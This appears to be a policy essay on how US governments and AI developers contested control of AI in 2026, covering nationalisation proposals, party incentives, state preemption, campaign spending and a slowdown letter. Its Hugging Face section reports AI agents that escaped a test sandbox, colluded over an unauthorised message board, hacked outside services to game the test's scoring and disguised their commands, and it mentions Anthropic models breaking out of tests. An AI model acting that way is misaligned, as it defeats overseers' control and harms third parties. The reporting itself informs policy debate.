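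Altman has also expressed sympathy for the idea. Shortly after OpenAI signed its contract with the Pentagon, he wrote that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* reports that he concluded by suggesting closer partnerships between governments and companies, so he wasn't asking the state to take over OpenAI. The article argues for a larger state role, because self-improving AI could give one company a lead its rivals couldn't close and because a democratic government answers to voters.

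Ackerman argues for nationalisation from the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich men should not own. He notes that some AI researchers continue to build AI even though they think it may kill everyone. He argues that if they are right, private owners are taking an intolerable risk with other people's lives, and if they are exaggerating to attract investors, the owners are committing fraud. Either way, he sees a contest over sovereignty that the public has to win.

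Ackerman wants to use the Defense Production Act to nationalise AI developers without compensating their owners. Existing law doesn't allow this, because the Act no longer includes a power to seize property and the Constitution requires compensation. He also accuses developers of embedding AI in the national security state, but nationalisation would put that state in charge of the models. His argument would be stronger if he explained which institution should control the models and how it would stop a president from using them for surveillance or repression.

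### The case against

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both full state ownership and "soft" nationalisation, by which he means equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. He sees competition as a way to discover which products and business models work. If the state owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support, and would probably protect their own investments from new rivals. He prefers general regulations and broad taxes.

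This is a serious objection to a state monopoly, but a weaker one to a small, non-voting stake, because a shareholder without votes doesn't choose technical approaches. Thierer would have to show that officials would use their other powers to favour the companies they partly owned, which is also DeHaven's concern.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with a great deal of uncertainty, that merging all Western AI development into one project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing developers have the expertise to notice when a rival hides something in a model, and a reason to expose it. They also sell their best systems widely because customers could otherwise go elsewhere. A single project could keep its best model for itself, and it would work closely with one president.

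Lawmakers could try to limit the project's power by requiring it to publish its risk assessments, stay out of lobbying and let many companies sell its models. But a project with no competitors could stop selling its best models without losing business to anyone. Forethought doubts that outsiders could enforce such rules once the project became extremely powerful.

A single project would have some security advantages, with fewer systems to defend and more money and better government protection for each. But it would also be a more attractive target, and a very large organisation would still have many employees and buildings to protect. Forethought thinks the model would be harder for most thieves to steal, but not necessarily for China, which would have more reason to try. The government could also require strong security at several companies without merging them.

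The effect on the race with China is just as uncertain. Pooling American computing power might increase the American lead and give the country time to slow down before the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by combining its own developers, stealing more technology, or blockading Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the American project.

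Whether a single AI project is worth the political danger depends on which disaster seems more likely. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping human control at under 10%, and they worry more about a small group using AI to seize power. Someone who thinks AI is likely to escape control might accept that danger if a single project made an escape easier to stop.

Forethought doubts that a single AI project is inevitable, which some people give as a reason for governments to design a good one early. Rising costs would reduce the number of developers, but two could survive if the total revenue from the technology was more than twice the cost of developing it. A government has national security reasons to be heavily involved, but it can do this through contracts and partnerships. A law could also stop the leading developer from getting too far ahead, for example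 by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power of its best one.

### What a government could not seize

A takeover would give officials the company's computers and current models, but it wouldn't force the researchers to stay. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a blog post by jhallard, points to the importance of tacit knowledge, practical skill that people haven't written down. Steelworkers and managers could keep making steel after Truman ordered the mills seized because everyone knew how the mills worked. An AI company depends much more on people who know why a training run is failing or which experiment to try next. Many of them could find work elsewhere, and those who aren't American citizens might not get security clearances.

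Scientists joined the wartime bomb project willingly, so state control doesn't always drive experts away. It would probably matter whether AI researchers believed in the cause. They might join a project to protect the country from an imminent attack but resign from one that began with the government punishing their employer. If they left, the seized models would quickly lose their value, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind.

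Foreign ownership would also complicate a takeover. Japan's SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX have invested in OpenAI, and state funds from Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. The United States' free trade agreement with Singapore, for example, requires compensation if either country expropriates the other's investors. The US government could compensate them, but a forced sale might make foreign investors less willing to finance American data centres and companies.

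Even a successful takeover would not give the government control over foreign developers. It could stop an American company from releasing a model, but it couldn't withdraw a Chinese open-weight model that people had already downloaded. A state project that slowed American research by even a few months could erase the country's short lead over China.

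## Do the incentives of government cut across party lines?

Both of the 2026 confrontations with Anthropic happened under President Trump, so they cannot be used to compare the parties. But President Biden used some of the same powers, members of Congress in both parties have proposed controls, and states governed by Democrats can be compared with states governed by Republicans over the same period.

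### The pressures of office

Some pressures come with the job, whoever holds it.

| Pressure | Why office-holders feel it | Which way it pushes them |
|---|---|---|
| Security | They answer for attacks on the country, including attacks that use a company's model | Towards control |
| Dependence on suppliers | Agencies and armed forces suffer if a developer withdraws | Towards control, or towards more suppliers |
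| Revenue | AI companies and data centres bring investment and taxes | Towards leniency |
| Jobs and voters' anger | Voters blame them for layoffs and higher electricity bills | Towards control |
| Rivalry with China | China may catch up if American developers slow down | Towards leniency at home and control of exports |
| Blame for disasters | After an accident, people ask why they allowed it | Towards control, mostly after the accident |

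Revenue and rivalry with China give governments some reason to support developers. So even if every government faces all six pressures, governments may spend most of their time encouraging the industry and only occasionally coerce a company.

A party out of office has different incentives. It gains when voters blame the government, and it can promise to ban a technology without having to enforce the ban or explain the lost investment. So harsh words from the opposition are weak evidence of what it would do in power. Better evidence that the pressure crosses party lines comes from politicians who demand controls that their own president opposes, or who would give new powers to a president they distrust.

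*Misalignment by design*, an essay from the libertarian think tank CEI, argues that every political faction wants to control AI. It traces federal ambitions for AI from a research plan under President Obama through Trump's first term and Biden's term. But those plans mostly concerned research, funding and guidance, so they show that both parties wanted to influence AI, not that both would coerce developers.

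### What Biden did

Biden's 2023 order under the Defense Production Act required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any developer had announced using at the time. Companies also had to describe how they protected these models' weights. The order gave officials no power to block a release.

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require every company training models above a computing threshold to report information to the government. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. Thirteen months later, his Pentagon threatened to use the same Act against Anthropic, though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the company's product rather than information.

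Biden also tried to control exports of AI models. A week before he left office, his Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to most countries. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. A year later, the order against Fable went further than Biden's rule by covering ordinary use of a running model as well as its weights.

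Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, has said that Biden's officials privately wanted much more control over AI. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss that officials had warned him that spring against funding AI start-ups. He said they expected two or three large companies to dominate AI under close government control. Former officials have disputed his account, and neither side has published a record of the meetings. Andreessen had endorsed Trump by the time of the interview, and his firm invests in AI start-ups, which such a policy would hurt.

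Andreessen's account also doesn't match the administration's public position. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being, although limiting AI to a few companies would have required such restrictions. If the account is accurate, it is the best evidence that Democrats too wanted close control of developers. But it is one side's recollection of a private conversation, so it can't support much of the argument.

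### Free-market language under Trump

The Trump administration has generally described itself as the industry's partner. In September 2026, Vice President JD Vance praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Under an industry accord unveiled by the White House, leading companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A committee to oversee those teams is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026).

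Trump said that month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. After the midterm elections, he said he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026).

Yet the same administration designated one developer a supply-chain risk and forced it to withdraw a model. Days after the midterms, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). He also put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", whose other leaders include Emil Michael of the Pentagon.

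These positions conflict less than they seem to, since a president can want developers to grow as fast as possible and still expect them to obey him. The pressures of office would produce much the same mixture, because a president has to promote growth to raise revenue and compete with China, but also needs some control over developers for security.

Rivalry with China has affected officials differently, and on chip exports the president disagreed with leading members of both parties. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Brian Mast, a Republican committee chairman, released the records of these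 approvals. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when AI agents escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services.

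METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI, published an independent assessment in August. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) summarises their findings:

- More than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.
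- About 700 of them later joined the attack.
- The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked, so that they could fool it.
- About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful attempts to disguise which commands an agent had run, though these were small in scale.

On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Republican who leads a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, began investigating OpenAI. According to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, he sent the company 16 questions and called its decision to continue testing "reckless". Hawley said OpenAI had known the agents were misbehaving, but METR's assessment did not establish when the company found out. OpenAI replied that it had investigated thoroughly and published a detailed report.

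The next day Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about the risks of its models, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. Hawley's letter is stronger evidence of cross-party pressure because his party held the White House and preferred voluntary commitments. But he has criticised large technology companies for years, so he isn't a typical Republican.

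At the end of September, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack can't have caused it.

The demand for regulation also predated the attack. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published a draft bill on 4 June, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. But the attack gave supporters of regulation a real example of agents evading human control. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have since proposed making the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents.

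### What Congress might do

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the best evidence that members of both parties would accept strong federal powers. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or even internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan, a Democrat, was willing to give this power to a secretary whom Trump had appointed, and Obernolte, a Republican, was willing to let a future Democratic secretary inherit it.

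Some Democrats want to go much further. Greg Casar introduced the House version of Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. Ted Lieu plans to push a bill that would make companies keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. When Meta's chief AI officer warned after the midterms that people could lose control of AI, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded that Congress's top priority should be to restrain the leading developers, pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, Common Dreams reports.

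These lawmakers may be sincere, but they don't run the executive branch. If a pause damaged the economy or helped China, voters might blame the president who enforced it. The FRONTIER Act's more limited power is a better guide to what both parties might accept while governing.

Congress has also found it much easier to agree that AI needs rules than to pass any. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, but little followed. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone votes, they would need 31 votes beyond their own in the House and 11 in the Senate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for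 a Sensible Approach*, therefore expects that only fairly light regulation could become law.

### Washington against the states

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Almost every Republican senator voted against a policy that much of the industry wanted.

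Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His order of December 2025 created a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws, and denied some broadband funding to states whose AI laws were "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws are pre-empted, meaning they have no force because they conflict with federal rules. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to pre-empt state law.

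This conflict complicates the claim that government and developers are natural opponents, because the federal government was using its power to protect developers from other American governments. For example, the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law. Colorado's Democratic governor signed a weaker replacement before any court ruled.

The industry has a practical argument for a single set of rules. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the trade group CCIA. The group's head, Matt Schruers, pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can collect to do so. He said such conflicts could be especially expensive for small companies.

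State politicians of both parties have nevertheless defended their right to regulate. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. At a panel in December, he objected to the FRONTIER Act's three-year limit on state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Florida's incoming Republican governor, Byron Donalds, also endorsed state regulation, although a pro-industry group had spent over $2 million supporting him. Trahan is now rewriting her bill so that stricter state laws would survive, but Obernolte had not accepted her changes by the end of November.

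Democratic governors haven't always sided with regulators. Gavin Newsom of California, where many leading developers are based, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres before the 2026 elections, according to a Democratic campaign adviser quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Abbott lost and Shapiro won. The adviser saw their shift as a sign of public resistance but hadn't seen either governor's polling.

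In these disputes, a politician's job often explains their position as much as their party does. Governors hear from residents about water, noise and electricity bills, and they don't command the national armed forces or have responsibility for competing with China. A president is more likely to worry that 50 sets of state rules will slow the whole industry.

### What voters wanted

Opposition to data centres crosses party lines. Talking Points Memo reports on an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, also found growing concern about AI's environmental effects. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) presents this concern as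 uniting the parties.

On election day, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed them and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes.

But people can oppose a local data centre without wanting the government to control AI companies. When respondents to the August survey explained their opposition to data centres, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and the industry. Many people might object just as strongly to a government-owned data centre beside their homes.

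Polls gave different pictures of how much AI mattered in the election, depending on how they asked about it. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the issues that drove votes, at 1%. Both results can be right, since a voter may consider AI important but care more about other issues. Buchanan also found support for action against AI companies, as well as against health insurers and drug companies.

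Most Republicans in the exit polls opposed a local data centre but still voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In the August survey, opponents of data centres leaned towards Democratic candidates even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics, though this doesn't prove that the issue changed their votes. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes Democratic voters as united against Trump but divided over which issues mattered most, so their victory was at most a partial mandate on AI.

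*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Democrats Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio drew on voters' unease about the many data centres being built in their states and defeated Republican incumbents. This was easier because Republicans governed in Washington. If Democrats are in power when jobs disappear or electricity bills rise, Republicans will have the same opportunity.

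### Money from both sides

Companies and investors also spent heavily on the elections. The two main AI networks supported candidates of both parties but disagreed about regulation.

| Network | Main backers | What it wants | Spending | Congressional candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and others | Stricter regulation | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 |
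| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others | Light federal regulation | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report published a few days after the vote. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

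The networks fought most directly over Alex Bores, the Democrat who wrote New York's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him in a congressional primary in June, while Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. Bores lost, but the contest angered many OpenAI employees, and Brockman cancelled a second planned donation of $25 million.

Both networks then largely withdrew from direct spending. They spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to an analysis by *The Intercept* cited in HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), which counts AI and cryptocurrency groups together, found that their side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the following morning.

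These results weaken the idea that developers can buy a friendly government. But as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out, AI bills need 60 Senate votes, so a minority of sympathetic senators could be enough to block regulation.

### The case that party decides

The rival, partisan explanation is that governments of either party may want influence over AI, but party determines which companies they punish, which powers they use and how carefully they follow the law. In Noahpinion, Smith acknowledged that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic looked partisan, because people associated the company with the left and the administration regarded it as "woke", but he thought partisanship was only a superficial explanation. If the administration would have treated another company better for making the same demands, partisanship explains more of the dispute than he allows.

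The government's treatment of OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack supports that suspicion. In June, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable because of a bypass that Anthropic called minor. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company. Press accounts describe investigations and voluntary commitments afterward, but no order against an OpenAI model. Brockman and his wife gave $50 million in the 2026 campaign, mostly to Republican causes, while Amodei funded a network that wanted stricter rules.

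The difference is suspicious but doesn't prove favouritism, since it could have other causes. The attack came mainly from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so there was no public product to withdraw. OpenAI had also agreed in June to release its new models in stages.

Nvidia is a clearer example of a president helping an ally. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had grown close to Trump before resigning in November during a security scandal. Lau and colleagues report that Trump lobbied the board directly to bring Huang back, and the board did so 11 days after he left. Five Democratic senators demanded to know why Trump had intervened. If security and rivalry with China had been Trump's main concerns, he would have had good reason not to intervene.

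Investors may also judge a policy differently depending on who is in power. Mike Masnick of Techdirt points out that some venture capitalists furiously attacked Biden's fairly weak AI policies but said little when Trump discussed taking public stakes in their industry. Andreessen joined a Pentagon policy board in June. This is good evidence that access affects who complains, but weaker evidence about what officials want, since a government can seek control whether or not investors object.

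Party also doesn't explain when the Pentagon changed its mind, since both the Biden administration and, in 2025, the Trump administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions. Not all Republicans approved of the punishment. Dean Ball, who had worked for Trump, condemned it, and Hawley concentrated on OpenAI instead. Trump's personal relationships and willingness to test the law may explain more than Republican beliefs do. If so, the next Republican president might treat developers differently.

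### What would separate the explanations

The best test would be whether a Democratic administration imposed similar controls on a company close to it. Anthropic might be such a company, since Smith describes it as left-leaning and many Democrats share its support for stricter rules. If a Democratic president forced Anthropic to withdraw a model because of its capabilities, party loyalty would not explain the decision well.

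Some events would be much weaker evidence. A reader of Smith's column warned that a Democratic president could label SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril supply-chain risks, just as Trump's Pentagon labelled Anthropic. This would show that both parties were willing to misuse the same tool, but we would expect it under either explanation, because the owners or founders of all three companies include prominent Republican donors.

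Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks the two explanations are equally likely. They put the chance that a Democratic administration would restrict a friendly developer within four years at 60% if the pressures of office matter most, and at 15% if party matters most. Seeing such a restriction should raise their confidence that the pressures of office matter most from 50% to 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.15), or 80%. If both explanations gave a 70% chance of action against Musk's companies, seeing that action should leave their confidence at 50%.

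A Republican administration could provide similar evidence by restricting xAI or OpenAI after a serious failure. The powers that a new president kept would also be evidence. If a Democratic president ended the supply-chain-risk designation but continued to restrict dangerous models, that would support a mixed explanation, in which the pressures of office lead governments to seek control and party affects how they use it.

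An earlier test will come in Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies, Nvidia and Musk's businesses when they take over committees in January 2027. Democrats have partisan reasons to investigate Musk's businesses and Nvidia, because Musk spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections and Nvidia's chief executive is close to Trump. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken out of their tests and breached three organisations earlier in the year. If Democratic committees question Anthropic under oath as thoroughly as they question its rivals, it will be harder to attribute the questioning to partisanship.

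## What power do developers have, and when do they side with governments?

A developer that receives an unwelcome demand from the government can fight it, obey it or bargain, whichever party is in power. Anthropic did all three in 2026. It sued the Pentagon, shut off Fable within hours of an order it considered mistaken, and then promised officials early access to future models. How well each choice works depends on what the developer and the government can do to each other.

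### What developers can use against a government

The courts gave Anthropic limited protection. They stopped the broadest parts of the Pentagon's ban but let the supply-chain label stand. Courts are also slow compared with a product launch, and Anthropic relied on negotiation to get Fable back.

A developer gains time when officials can't easily replace its product. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, but OpenAI had agreed within hours to take Anthropic's place. A developer would be much harder to replace if automated research put it far ahead of its rivals.

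Other technology companies are unreliable allies because they invest in developers, supply them and compete with them at the same time. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, yet Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury about the flaw in Fable's safeguards.

Skilled researchers are scarce, so employers have to listen to them. During the Pentagon dispute, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting limits on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their complaint that officials were trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in". OpenAI signed with the Pentagon anyway, but stressed that it had kept similar restrictions. Staff seem to have more influence over their own company than over the government.

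Lobbying works better against Congress than against the president. A minority of senators can block a bill, but neither the supply-chain designation nor the Fable order required a vote. The industry's rival political groups also partly cancelled each other out in the 2026 elections.

A developer could also threaten to leave the country. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists this among the ways companies deter regulation and gives Singapore as an example of a country that might give in, since technology made up 17.7% of its economy in 2024. The threat is much weaker against the United States. A company can move its headquarters, but it can't quickly move its data centres, and export controls can stop it from taking its models' weights abroad. The new host government would also have the same reasons to want control. Anthropic stayed in the United States through both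 disputes and listed its shares there in November.

### What the government can use against them

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Patel wrote that the Pentagon dispute showed the government had far more leverage over companies than people had realised. His examples included antitrust enforcement, permits for power generation and other technology companies' government contracts. Officials can also use visas and chips as leverage.

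| Source of leverage | What officials can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and power | Delay nuclear reactors, interstate gas pipelines and projects on federal land | States and local authorities approve most power plants and data centres |
| Antitrust law | Investigate a company, oppose its mergers or ask a court to break it up | Cases take years, and judges decide them |
| Contracts | Drop a developer, or press its partners to do so | Developers earn most of their money elsewhere |
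| Visas | Make it slow or expensive to hire foreign researchers | Researchers may go to a rival country instead |
| Chips | Refuse export licences for overseas data centres, or put government orders first | Shortages would slow American research too |

Governments have leverage over developers through permits for new power generation, because a delay at any level of government can hurt a developer in a hurry. Patel says the federal government controls these permits, which overstates its role. Singh and Reuel expect data centres worldwide to use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, more than double the present amount, so this leverage is growing.

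An ordinary policy, such as the rules on visas, can become a bargaining tool. In September 2025 Trump set a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. He also let officials exempt whole companies if they thought the exemption was in the national interest. A developer that needs an exemption has a reason to stay on good terms with the officials who grant it.

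Patel also worries that officials could quietly make a cloud company's contracts depend on it not working with a developer they dislike. Hegseth tried to impose such a ban publicly, so Anthropic could challenge it in court. If officials instead pressured a supplier in private, a judge would have much less evidence to examine.

Officials can use many of these powers within days, whereas most of a developer's responses take months or depend on other people. The US government therefore has a large advantage in a short dispute. But it can't badly hurt a leading developer without also harming its own interests, such as tax revenue and a lead over China.

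### When both sides gain

Leverage matters less when states and AI companies want the same thing. Singh and Reuel argue that other scholars too often describe the two as opponents who can gain power only at each other's expense. They define power as the ability to influence, constrain or enable the other side, and they describe four relationships, each with political, economic and technical forms. The table shows their main example of each relationship, alongside one from the disputes of 2026.

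| Relationship | Singh and Reuel's example | An example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A company weakens the state | Foreign groups use Meta's platforms to interfere in American elections | Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms |
| The state weakens a company | The European Union imposes rules and fines | The Commerce Department restricts Fable |
| A company strengthens the state | DeepSeek supplies Chinese public services and surveillance systems | Claude supports US operations in Iran |
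| The state strengthens a company | Trump removes Biden's AI rules and promotes Stargate, a private data-centre project | The Justice Department sues over Colorado's AI law |

Anthropic appears in three of the four rows, so a company can strengthen a government and quarrel with it in the same month. A single decision can also have several effects, as when the Pentagon expelled Claude, weakening Anthropic and giving OpenAI a valuable customer.

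This is a good answer to anyone who expects constant conflict, but a weaker one to Ben Thompson, who predicted that the state would crush a developer only if the developer refused to be subordinate. When a company does what the government wants, Thompson would call it submission, while Singh and Reuel would call it cooperation. Their categories can describe almost any event, so they don't predict which relationship will develop.

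Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no way to measure gains and losses of power, and that they consider only the immediate effects of each action, which can mislead. In their example, a company that helps a government watch its citizens makes that government stronger at first, but the government may later be unable to rule without the company's technology.

The examples from 2026 suggest that developers side with governments when officials offer something the developers want, such as protection from state laws, and when refusing would hurt them more than agreeing. Developers also cooperate when they want rules that would bind their rivals. Such bargains can give both the government and the company more power while harming the public.

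### The East India Company

The English East India Company is the best-known example of a private firm that both served a state and rivalled one in power. Queen Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. It won control of Bengal in battle in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the region's taxes. By the early nineteenth century, as Singh and Reuel note, it had a private army and its own system of government. The army had more than 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

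British governments tolerated the East India Company for generations, although Weber's definition of the state seems to rule out a company with its own army. The company expanded British power at little direct cost to the Treasury, and from 1767 it paid the government £400,000 a year. Many members of Parliament owned its shares. Its army was months away by sea, so it posed no threat to London.

The East India Company's weakness was money. By 1772, after a famine in Bengal, heavy military spending and poor tea sales, it couldn't pay its debts. Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773, limited its dividends until it repaid the loan, and passed the Regulating Act. The Act created a governor-general for Bengal and made the directors show ministers their correspondence from India. Parliament also helped the company sell its surplus tea in America, which led to the Boston Tea Party.

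The company could still resist government control. In 1783 the politician Charles James Fox tried to put it under commissioners chosen by Parliament. The company campaigned against his bill, King George III persuaded the House of Lords to reject it, and Fox's government fell. In 1784 his rival William Pitt passed a milder law, an early form of soft nationalisation. It let the company keep its trade and its right to appoint officials in India, but a government board now supervised its political and military decisions.

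Parliament ended most of the East India Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and stopped it from trading altogether in 1833. The company still governed much of India until 1858, when Parliament transferred its territories and army to the Crown, a year after its own soldiers began a large rebellion. Its shareholders kept receiving a 10.5% annual dividend, funded by Indian taxes, until the government bought them out in 1874 at £200 for every £100 of stock.

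The East India Company's history supports Thompson and Smith's view of the outcome, since the state did eventually take the company's army. But it counts against the idea that a state must act early. Britain took 85 years to go from regulating the company to taking it over, and it acted mainly in response to the company's failures. An AI developer may have less time, because its technology can spread in days and its data centres are often in the same country as the government. But a financial rescue or a disaster could still give officials the kind of opportunity to intervene that Parliament had in 1773 and 1858.

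### Promises to slow down

In 2026 many people inside AI companies asked the government for help. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their problem, which is that any company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors.

Suppose two developers can each slow down or race. Using invented payoffs, each gets 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer slowing down together to racing together. Neither can trust the other's promise to slow down, and the same problem can lead states to war.

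A penalty could solve the problem. If outsiders catch a racing developer with probability *q* and impose a loss of *F*, the average penalty for racing is *qF*. Slowing down becomes the better choice once *qF* exceeds 1, so with a 50% chance of detection, *F* must exceed 2. If nobody can detect a broken promise, or nobody will punish it, keeping the promise depends on the developer's goodwill.

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. Its signatories asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) reports that they included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan.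 A day later, the letter had 1,224 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The letter was not binding. It called for the ability to slow down if necessary, but no company promised to do so. Its main value was to show each company's staff that their rivals shared their concern.

Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He was worried that AI was helping to build its successors, and that agents more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face could do far more damage. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He proposed that:

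- every leading developer give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as employees;
- developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress;
- democratic governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian ones.

Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions a suspicion that Amodei's essay was marketing for Anthropic's coming share sale, but chooses to take Amodei's worries at face value.

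### What the evaluators found

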